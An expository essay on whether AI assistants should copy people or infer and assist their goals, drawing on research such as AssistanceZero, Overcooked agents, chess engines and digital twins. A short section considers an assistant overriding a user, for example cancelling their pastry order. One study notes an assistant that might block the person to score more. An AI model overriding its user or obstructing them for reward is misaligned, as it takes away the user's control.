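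Posts from the accounts people followed matched the followers' stated values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. For posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with values, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to things that annoy them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

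This is a plausible explanation of how a feed could drift away from its users' values, but there is little evidence for it. About 65 of the 961 actions in the analysis (6.8%) were replies. In a repeat of the study, the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly (0.04) and still conflicted with Democrats' (−0.20). Epstein and colleagues say future work has to test the proposed mechanism causally.

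### What each reply has to assume

One reply is to learn from people's reflective choices and give less weight to their impulsive ones. In a preprint of their Twitter study, Milli and colleagues describe two such methods. The first uses clicks and viewing time only to the extent that they match what people say they want. The second uses the times when people return to a platform. This fits the two-selves model, in which the reflective self decides whether to visit. In the lunch example, a developer could train the copy on orders the person placed the evening before.

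If those orders were salad every time, reading A would look more likely. But the person might be bad at predicting in the evening what they will enjoy at noon. To prefer the evening orders, the developer has to assume that planning ahead reveals the person's values. Iterated amplification relies on a similar assumption about an hour of thought with help.

Asking people what they value seems more direct than inferring it from their behaviour. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes having a language model talk with each user to help them work out how they want an AI to act. The reasoning is that people in a new situation often form their preferences only as they think about it.

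If people form their preferences during the conversation, the system asking the questions can influence those preferences. "Do you still want to eat more healthily?" and "Do you fancy a treat?" may lead the same person to order different food. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want. Asking people what they want therefore assumes that they know their preferences well enough and that the questions don't determine them.

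A third reply is to state the assumptions about error and build them into the method. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options exponentially more likely:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(c)\big)$$

Here $U(c)$ is the value of option $c$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, the ten lunches imply that salad is worth $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ points more than pastry. An assistant using this model would order whichever dish the person had chosen most often, as would a copy that always takes its most probable action. More data would only increase the assistant's confidence in that choice.

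In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that real mistakes are systematic, and that a list of known biases may leave out important ones. They favour models of resource rationality, which narrow down which mistakes are likely by treating people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. Mindermann and Armstrong were more doubtful. They thought that explaining biases as efficient in the environments where people evolved would be extremely hard in practice and would wrongly equate human goals with evolution's.

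How much an observer can learn about what a person values from their behaviour depends on what the observer assumes about that person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which kind the viewer likes best by guessing whatever they chose last. No method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other kinds, because someone who ends up watching only thrillers doesn't show whether they like comedies almost as much.

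If we assume instead that the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule and that their estimates become accurate over time, the observer can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant. The viewer still chooses comedies sometimes, and how often they do shows how much they like them. This extra information comes from the assumption about how the viewer chooses, which would be wrong for someone who watches comedies only when their children are in the room.

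The last reply is to avoid inferring what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham chose to measure people's ability to reach many possible goals, partly because human goals change and behaviour may not identify them. However, their robot needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a planner, and behaviour alone can reveal neither the planner nor the goal. The original 2005 measure of empowerment avoids this problem because it depends only on what actions can bring about, but it counts options that nobody would use.

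The four positions therefore need different assumptions before they can claim to serve the person:

| Position | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Copy the person as they are | The person's mistakes are rare or harmless enough to repeat |
| Copy them with more time and help | Time and help remove mistakes without changing what the person cares about |
| Infer the goal and assist | An account of how people's goals lead to their actions, including their errors |
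| Widen what they can do | More influence is good for the person, and for goal-based measures, an account of how people act on each goal |

Copying a person requires the fewest assumptions at the start, because a developer can train an accurate copy without any view about what the person values. The assumption that behaviour shows a person's values matters only when someone claims that the copy is good for that person.

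### Overriding people for their own good

An assistant that concludes the person really wants salad might cancel a pastry they have just ordered. Economists have argued for years about a policy version of this, in which an adviser works out what people would choose if they made no errors and steers them towards it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they think is wrong both as psychology and as philosophy. If there is no inner rational agent, there may be no fact about what someone would order if hunger, mood and the menu's layout had no effect on them.

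Defenders of the method deny that they need an inner agent. But critics of paternalism also face a problem, because people often choose differently in situations where the difference doesn't seem to matter. Someone who picks salad from one menu and pastry from another hasn't shown a consistent preference that economists could respect. In a discussion of Sugden's work, Thoma (2020) asks how economists can then measure people's welfare and still avoid paternalism.

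A social media feed that follows people's behaviour has to weigh replies against reposts, and either choice favours some of a person's inclinations over others. So a developer who promises to follow whatever users do still has to decide which inclinations to favour. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), there is no purely technical answer to when an AI may resist someone's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, or to who has the standing to define flourishing.

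The charge of paternalism seems to me to be about what the assistant does with its conclusion more than about whether it draws one.

An assistant that suspects reading A could cancel the pastry, or it could remind the person what they said about salad and then order whatever they choose. The reminder may annoy the person, but they can ignore it, and their reaction is further evidence about which reading is right.

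A harder case is someone who tells the assistant one evening to refuse any request for pastry, then asks for a pastry the next day. If the assistant refuses, it follows one of the person's instructions and overrides the other. The person's behaviour doesn't settle which instruction should take priority, so the developer or the person has to decide in advance.

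## Experiments that compare copying with assisting

It is hard to say which of two assistants helped a person more when it is unclear which of the person's wishes should count. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving each participant a goal, hiding it from the assistant, and measuring how much work the assistant saves. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley did this with Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes.

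The participant sees a translucent blueprint of a house. The assistant sees only the half-built house and a record of both players' actions. The building site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. That allows more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point when either makes a mistake.

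### Predicting the house and the builder

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, but it did not help. A simulated builder needed 200 actions alone and 203 with the assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The researchers then removed the part of the network that remembers earlier moves, gave the assistant points only for its own blocks, and added a bonus for choosing the right type of block. Together, these changes reduced the builder's actions to 191. The researchers warn that scoring an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it may have an incentive to stop the person from placing any.

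Their own method, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network with a memory takes in the game so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- a rating of each action open to the assistant
- an estimate of the points still to come

The assistant then plans by tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero does in Go. A Go program can work out the result of a move from the rules, but here the result also depends on the person's next action and on a hidden blueprint. The search uses the network's predictions for both:

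1. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state of the building site and estimates the points, averaging over the possible houses.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't met before, then adds the network's estimate of the points still to come.

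The assistant runs 100 of these simulations before each action in training and 20 when it plays with people. It then favours the action it tried most often in the simulations.

Suppose the network gives an 80% probability that a place in the wall should be stone and a 20% probability that it should stay empty. Placing stone there is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points on average. If the probability of stone is only 40%, placing it is worth $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points, and the assistant does better by working elsewhere until the person's actions make the plan clearer.

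With this method, the same simulated builder needed only 158 actions. The assistant did just as well without the search after training, because the network had learned to choose the actions the search would have chosen.

### Two assistants that copy

The researchers also built two assistants by imitation. One predicts the builder's next action. To train it, they had a model of human builders put up houses in 10,000 games, removed the blueprints from the record, and trained a new network on the rest. This assistant acts mainly when one action is very likely, much as the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues stops where code becomes hard to predict.

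The other copies an expert helper. It starts from the first network and trains further on recordings of an experienced player who helped people build but did not see the blueprint. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning of a language model. To get good results from it, the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

They then tested all three assistants on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training:

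| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house the assistant built | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

AssistanceZero saved the builder about 27% of their actions, and the two imitators saved about 2%. But the builder was simulated, and AssistanceZero had trained with the same simulation, which may have given it an advantage.

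The study with people is better evidence. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it once alone, once with the assistant that copies an expert, once with AssistanceZero, and once with a human expert, in varying order. They were not told anything about their helpers, and they rated each one from 1 to 5 afterward.

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
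|---|---|---|
| Copies an expert helper | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it got several blocks wrong and the person broke one or two of them, it broke the rest. Participants said the assistant that copied an expert was no help at all.

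Sixteen people are enough to show a gap this large, but its cause is less certain. The expert-copying assistant learned to help from only nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with a simulated builder, and the game scored every block. An imitator trained on thousands of recordings of expert helpers might do far better. But such recordings are hard to collect and simulated practice is fairly easy to run, so the result does favour the assistance objective when demonstrations of good help are scarce.

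The evidence has other limits. All the human data for training came from 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, as most chatbots are. They thought raters would struggle to judge single actions, since more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more useful than a step up. The experiments also covered only one game, in which participants could look at a blueprint of exactly what they were supposed to want, so the doubts about the ten lunches didn't arise.

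### The imitation inside the winning assistant

AssistanceZero is trained with a simulated builder, and the researchers compared eight. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. Three were trained to copy people, one on games people played alone, one on games they played with a helper, and one on both. The last three used a method called piKL, which takes likely actions from a model that copies people and searches among them for those that help finish the house.

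| Simulated builder | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with a helper | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Copy, from games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Copy, from games with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Copy, from both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
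| Copy with planning, from games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Copy with planning, from games with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| Copy with planning, from both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 1.89 means the model typically assigned the person's action a probability of about 15%. An error of 12.23 means a typical probability of about one in 200,000.

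Efficient builders were very poor models of people. The plain copies predicted people best one action at a time but built much more slowly than people, apparently because their small errors added up over a long game. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse and brought the pace close to people's. The balance between copying and planning can be adjusted. With more weight on the copy, the prediction error fell to 1.91, but only 36% of the house was built after five minutes. With less weight on it, the error was 2.28 and 60% of the house was built. The KL penalty in language-model training makes roughly the same compromise.

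The researchers trained an assistant with each simulated builder and tested it with all the others. Builders that combined copying people with planning generally produced the best assistants, and efficient builders produced the worst. The builder that predicted single actions most accurately was therefore not the best training partner, presumably because an assistant also needs to practise with a builder that finishes the house.

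AssistanceZero therefore relied heavily on imitation. It practiced with a partial copy of people and learned to predict what that partner would do next. But it learned how to help by trying to raise the shared score, without any recordings of helpers. Wyeth expected an assistant for a wide range of tasks to need an extremely detailed model of the person, but a rough model based on 18 games was enough for building small houses.

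### Cooks who expect a partner like themselves

Micah Carroll, the human expert in the Minecraft study, had found the same pattern six years earlier in a different game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made a simple version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points.

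At the time, the most successful game-playing programs had learned by playing against themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because a human opponent's mistakes only help the program. In a cooperative game, a human partner's mistakes can lower the score they share. In one of their examples, a program makes a choice that will earn the pair 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point.

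The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to copy the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this copy as its partner. In simulation, they paired this agent, the copy and two kinds of self-trained agent with a second copy, made from separate recordings. The agent that had trained with a copy did best, and the copy tended to do better than the self-trained agents.

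Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one agent. The agent trained with a copy scored significantly higher than both kinds of self-trained agent. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better self-trained agent in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it could lead or follow the person. The self-trained agents usually played as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

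The plain copy never played with real people, so its ranking is based on simulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that their best agent sometimes scored more than two people playing together, which a copy of those people would be unlikely to do. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to the kitchens where the agent scored higher than the human pairs.

They also found that a bad model of the partner can do harm. A planning program did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner. When it used the first copy as its model but was paired with the second, it got stuck in loops.

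Carroll and colleagues considered whether they got their result simply because training with a copy exposes an agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, have since combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained several agents by self-play in thousands of generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each so that the group varied in skill. They then trained a final agent with this group as its partners and had it predict the next state of the game, which partly depends on what the partner does.

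Zhang and colleagues compared six agents in a study with 73 people, and the final agent had the highest average score in two kitchens it had never trained in. It predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had learned nothing from recordings of people. Without the prediction task, agents coordinated less well with unfamiliar partners. The final agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation with a skilled AI partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to fill the other. With a beginner, it more often walked to the fuller pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

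This weakens the case for recording people, at least in Overcooked, but not for predicting them. The conclusion about recording is uncertain, though, because none of the five rival agents in the human study had trained on recordings of people either. *CooT* (2025) also tested an agent that learns about its partner during play, and half of the 36 participants preferred it to the others they tried.

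Copies of people are still useful for testing. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results with copies trained on human demonstrations and with 40 real participants. Zhang and colleagues also used copies.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

In Overcooked, both cooks have roughly the same abilities, but in chess researchers can pair a very strong player with a weak one. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) used two team versions of chess. In the tag-team version, a random draw before each move decides which partner makes it. In hand-and-brain chess, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type.

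A strong engine can be a poor partner because it chooses moves that only a strong player could follow up. Suppose an attack gives a 90% chance of winning if the next move is right and 30% if it is wrong, while a quiet move gives 70% whoever plays next. The engine would always find the right follow-up, but its partner would find it only one time in five, so the attack gives a 42% chance of winning when the partner moves next. If each is equally likely to move next, the attack's overall chance is $0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 42\% = 66\%$. The quiet move is better, but an engine that evaluates moves as if it will play every turn itself chooses the attack.

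Hamade and colleagues built three chess engines that take a weaker partner into account. They paired each engine with a weak player and had the pair play against an ordinary top engine with the same kind of partner. A score of 50 would mean the teams were equal.

| Stronger partner | Tag team | Hand and brain |
|---|---|---|
| The three engines built for weaker partners | 55.0 to 66.5 | 55.0 to 60.0 |
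| A copy of the weak player | 7.5 | 27.5 |

All three engines were weaker than the top engine at ordinary chess, so their advantage came from playing well with others. The copy's score is less informative about training objectives, because a copy of a weak player lacks the skill to help against a top engine.

The weak players were themselves copies from Maia, a family of engines that learn to predict the moves of human players at a given level. Further tests used models of 23 individual players. No people took part. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 members of a chess club played hand-and-brain chess, but they all had Maia as their partner, so the study had no engine built for weaker partners to compare it with. Fitting an engine to a particular person has become easier, and *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 2025 method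 that can model an individual player from a small number of games.

### A robot that repeats what its user did

Copying can also be most of what an assistant does. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, studied robot arms for people who use wheelchairs. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and its movement $a$ is a mixture of the user's command $a_H$ and the robot's suggestion $a_R$:

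$$a = \beta\, a_R + (1 - \beta)\, a_H$$

The robot learns what to suggest by imitating the user's earlier movements. A separate program compares the current movement with those earlier ones and raises $\beta$ when they are similar. If the user starts something new, $\beta$ falls towards zero and the user has control.

Ten people tried the arm. When they reached for objects it already knew about, the robot helped about as much as a standard method that infers the user's goal from a list. It started with no information about reaching for a cup or opening a drawer, but learned to do much of each task after three to six repetitions. The inference method can't help with goals that aren't on its list, and may get in the way. In one demonstration, its list contained only a notepad and a tape measure. When the user steered towards a drawer beside the notepad, the robot pulled towards the notepad,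 and the arm got stuck between them.

Copying works here because the robot serves the same person who demonstrates the task, and that person wants it done the same way again. In the Minecraft tests, the helper had a different job from the builder, and every house was new. Copying alone still isn't enough for the robot arm. When Jonnavittula and Losey relied on the imitator's own confidence estimate in simulation, it handed back control after small deviations from a task it had already seen five times. They also expect users who trust the robot to stop steering and let it move on its own, which their method doesn't account for.

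## What the person keeps or loses when a system acts in their place

The four positions disagree, lastly, on whether a good enough copy may act in a person's place, as a robot arm does when it moves on its own once its user stops steering. People who favour copying have a reason to allow this, because the copy does what the person would have done. But those who want to widen what someone can do have a reason to object, because a copy that always goes through the right door for you still leaves you with zero bits of empowerment.

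### How well a digital twin knows its person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and spending. The questions had taken each person almost two and a half hours to answer. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

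The researchers used two measures of how well each twin matched its person. Accuracy is how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Correlation is how well the twins' answers to a question show which people gave higher answers than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
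|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely changed accuracy. They improved correlation more, but 0.197 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time.

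The results of an earlier study sound far more encouraging. Researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, built a language-model agent from each transcript, and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Both results can be right because the studies used different measures.

Relative accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when they answer the same questions again two weeks later. This is fair because a copy can't be expected to match a person better than the person matches themselves, but it raises every score. In an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, 72% accuracy became 88% relative accuracy, so people must have been about 82% consistent. If people were equally consistent in the 19 new studies, the twins' relative accuracy there would be 91%, compared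 with 90% for a model that knew nothing about the person and 77% for random answers.

A relative accuracy of 85% therefore means little without a comparison. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the interview agents scored 83%, or 86% with survey answers added, while agents given only demographic facts scored 74%. So the interviews helped, and by more than the 500 answers did. But Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data are not public, which makes it hard to know how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

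The interview study also reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. An invented example with two people and their twins shows how much this matters:

| Agreement from 1 to 7 | Ana | Ben | Ana's twin | Ben's twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is important | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
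| Littering is fine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schools should teach maths | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Queue-jumping is fine | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across the four questions, each twin's answers correlate at 0.98 with its person's answers and are 92% accurate. But the twins have learned what people in general think and are identical, so we can't use them to find out whether Ana or Ben cares more about honesty.

The real twins had a milder form of this problem. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers. They also erred in consistent directions. Compared with the answers of the people they copied, the twins' answers showed more factual knowledge, more trust in others, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare.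 If a million twins voted, these shared errors would not cancel out, as most random errors would. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so some people would have a worse stand-in than others.

Giving a model more information about a person doesn't reliably make its imitation more accurate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to four language models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as those people. Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the answers. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait. With unusually high or low scorers, they often stayed near the middle anyway, or did well at one end of the scale and badly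 at the other. These models are old by now, and Facebook posts may not contain much about someone's personality.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with a German survey that has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They tested twins of 500 people on 183 held-back questions. The best correlation was 0.590, which by the same bell-curve calculation means correctly picking the higher of two people about 70% of the time. The best accuracy, from a different model, was 78.8%. Twins improved as they got more information, and a plain record of the person's past answers produced more accurate twins than a written summary. One likely reason for the higher correlation is that the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information. Someone's answers about their job and family help predict their other answers about household life. Peng and colleagues used entirely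 new studies, which is closer to what a stand-in would face when something unexpected comes up.

A twin can also be useful to researchers without being a good stand-in for anyone. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the average unchanged. In their tests, twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment while revealing little about which people differed from it. Newer models and richer data did not reliably help. A market researcher may need only the average, but someone who sends a twin to a meeting needs it to answer as they would.

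### Reaching the decision the person would have reached

A stand-in may not need to match the person's every answer. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues propose judging a representative by what the group decides. The representative may word things differently from the person as long as the outcome is equally good for everyone in the group. They argue that matching the person's words is too strict a test, because much of the wording makes no difference, and also too lenient, because small differences can build up as a discussion goes on.

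Let $\pi^*$ be how the group behaves when everyone takes part in person, and $\tilde{\pi}$ how it behaves with representatives. The measure is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\big[Q(\omega)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\big[Q(\omega)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the procedure for making the decision, $\omega$ is the outcome, and $f$ gives the probability of each outcome. $Q$ is how much each participant values an outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the two averages. The maximum means that a representative must do well under the least favourable procedure and set of values that the developers consider, and a perfect score is zero.

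In the United Kingdom, 2,290 people took part in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model drafted a statement it predicted the group would support, each person critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. Jarrett and colleagues worked from records of these exchanges. They trained other language models to write the critiques in people's place, then checked how much the revised statement changed.

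In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger of the two trained models (30 billion parameters) made the same point. The smaller one (one billion) wrote that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well. That critique was unobjectionable but left out the participant's concern.

Trained representatives led to revised statements that, by another language model's estimate, people would have liked about as much as the originals, even when the representatives replaced everyone in the group. Untrained representatives did noticeably worse. No participant read the revised statements, however. Participants had also written their own opinions, so the representatives took over only the second half of the discussion.

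When the researchers replaced just one person, the quality of the representative made less difference to the final statement. They think this is because the model that writes the statements tends to ignore critiques that stand out from the rest. Judging a representative by the result can therefore make a poor one look good. Suppose you and four others vote on where to eat, and each of the others is equally likely to choose either of two restaurants. Your vote changes the result only if they split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time, so a representative that tossed a coin would get the same restaurant as you in 81% of votes. The maximum in the formula could expose such a representative if the procedures include one in which your vote always decides, but the experiment used only one procedure.

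People also get more from taking part than the result. Someone at the meeting may hear an argument they hadn't considered and change their mind, and can explain afterwards why they agreed. If a representative goes instead, the person may get the same statement without understanding it or feeling bound by it. Jarrett and colleagues, however, built their representatives to try out decision procedures before people use them, and say they are not advocating substitutes for human accountability.

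### Who owns the copy and who uses it

If the copies were accurate, it would matter a great deal who used them. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) distinguish four roles: the target, whom the model imitates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who deals with it. People who argue for copying usually assume that the target and the operator are the same person. Even Wyeth, who worried that an emulation might turn against its original, was mostly thinking about one that works for that person.

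The paper's main example is an online tutoring company with one very popular tutor. When the tutor is ill, the company uses a model of them. If customers are just as happy, the company may wonder why it still needs the tutor, and then why it needs its other tutors. The tutor's position weakens as the copy improves. Unlike earlier machines, which mostly replaced people doing generic work, the model replaces someone customers asked for by name.

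McIlroy-Young describes a subtler version in a summary for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre in Toronto, in which the company trains the models on its tutors' emails and has the models reply when a tutor is busy. The tutor's reputation suffers if the model writes worse emails than the tutor, but if it writes better ones, customers start to compare the tutor unfavourably with the copy.

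Other people could also use a copy of you to prepare for meeting you. A job applicant might rehearse an interview dozens of times with a model of the interviewer, trying a boastful style and then a modest one. The applicant might learn that the interviewer likes baseball, owns two dogs and had a painful divorce, and bring these up as if by chance. People normally reveal something about themselves as they get to know someone, but the applicant has learned all this without doing so. Some of this rehearsal could benefit both sides, since the applicant may learn which of their real qualifications to mention. But the interviewer hasn't agreed to it and can't adjust for it.

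This research grew out of the group's models of individual chess players. A player whose model became popular might start losing to opponents who had practised against it. The researchers could not fully hide whose games they had used, because the way someone plays identifies them.

People can also operate copies of themselves. Suppose a chess coach earns $2,000 a week from 20 lessons at $100 each, and a model of the coach plays 1,000 practice games a week at $5 each. If the coach owns the model and students keep coming to lessons, the coach earns $7,000 a week. If a chess academy owns the same model, the academy gets the extra $5,000 and has less reason to pay for the coach's lessons.

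Even a copy that works for its owner can reduce the value of what it does. A thank-you email shows that the sender took the trouble to write it, so it means less if a model wrote it, even in the exact words the sender would have used. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether people should always label such messages, and whether it is deceptive to make your model more polite than you are. They add that a more accurate copy can pose a greater risk to someone's reputation, because people will blame a crude copy's rude remark on the software but may take the same remark from a very accurate copy as something the person would say.

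People may also trust a copy because it sounds like the person. Researchers trained a chatbot on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing, with his permission, and asked participants to pick out his real answer from among four of the chatbot's. They were right 1.2 times out of five on average, when guessing would give one, and experts on Dennett's work were right about half the time. But the test measured whether the answers sounded like Dennett, so a chatbot can pass it while giving answers he would disagree with.

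### Bargaining power

The tutor's problem illustrates a wider economic argument. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI which imitates what people already do makes them easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power, while AI that lets people do new things makes their work more valuable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, and the trap is that people who are no longer needed to produce anything have no way to improve their position. Even if a government shared out the wealth, these people would depend on whoever controlled the technology to let that continue.

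Part of Brynjolfsson's argument is about who can own knowledge. What a tutor knows about teaching is in the tutor's head, so an employer can't buy it, copy it or keep it when the tutor leaves. Once a model has learned it, a company can own it like any other asset. Brynjolfsson thinks economic and political power have been widely spread partly because many different people held useful knowledge, and that moving this knowledge into machines makes it possible to concentrate both kinds of power.

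Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation produces less wealth. If the ancient Greeks had built machines to do all their work, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure, but only ancient pottery and medicine. Most of the gains since then have come from things nobody could make before.

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's work can make another person more productive. Their example is the London taxi driver, who traditionally spent three or four years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps imitated that skill and made it free, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the apps also let almost anyone with a car do the same job.

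The model has two tasks, navigating and driving. Only some workers can navigate, but everyone can drive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled worker doing both tasks produces $100 in a shift and can be paid up to that amount, while anyone can earn $40 elsewhere. An AI then takes over navigation. A worker who only drives completes more trips, but splitting the job causes some waste, so each shift produces $120. The AI costs $36, and competition for drivers leads firms to pay them the remaining $84.

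| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One skilled worker | up to $100 | $84 |
| Two other workers, each | $40 | $84 |
| All three together | up to $180 | $252 |

The skilled worker can lose $16, but each of the others gains $44. If every worker had been skilled, adopting the AI would only have reduced pay. Agrawal and colleagues accept that this case would be a Turing trap. They conclude that the benefits depend on whose tasks the technology takes over, and that its designers' intention to imitate people is a poor guide to who will gain.

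This is a good reply to the general claim that imitating people harms workers, but it works less well for the copied tutor, because it depends on a second task that people still have to do. A navigation app leaves the driving to a person, but the copy of the tutor does all the tutoring. The other tutors don't gain from it, and the company may replace them too. The children might gain a great deal if good tutoring became cheap. The reply also assumes that firms have to compete for workers, which becomes less likely as AI takes over more of the tasks in a job.

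### The practice that people miss

People also lose practice when something else does their work. The best experiments on this tested assistants that did work for people, not copies of those people. A student who can't do algebra might get full marks with ChatGPT, but a faithful copy of that student couldn't do algebra either. The student would still do less of the work with a copy, as with an assistant.

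*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of one semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Some practised with their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards to protect learning. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

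| Compared with textbook and notes | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

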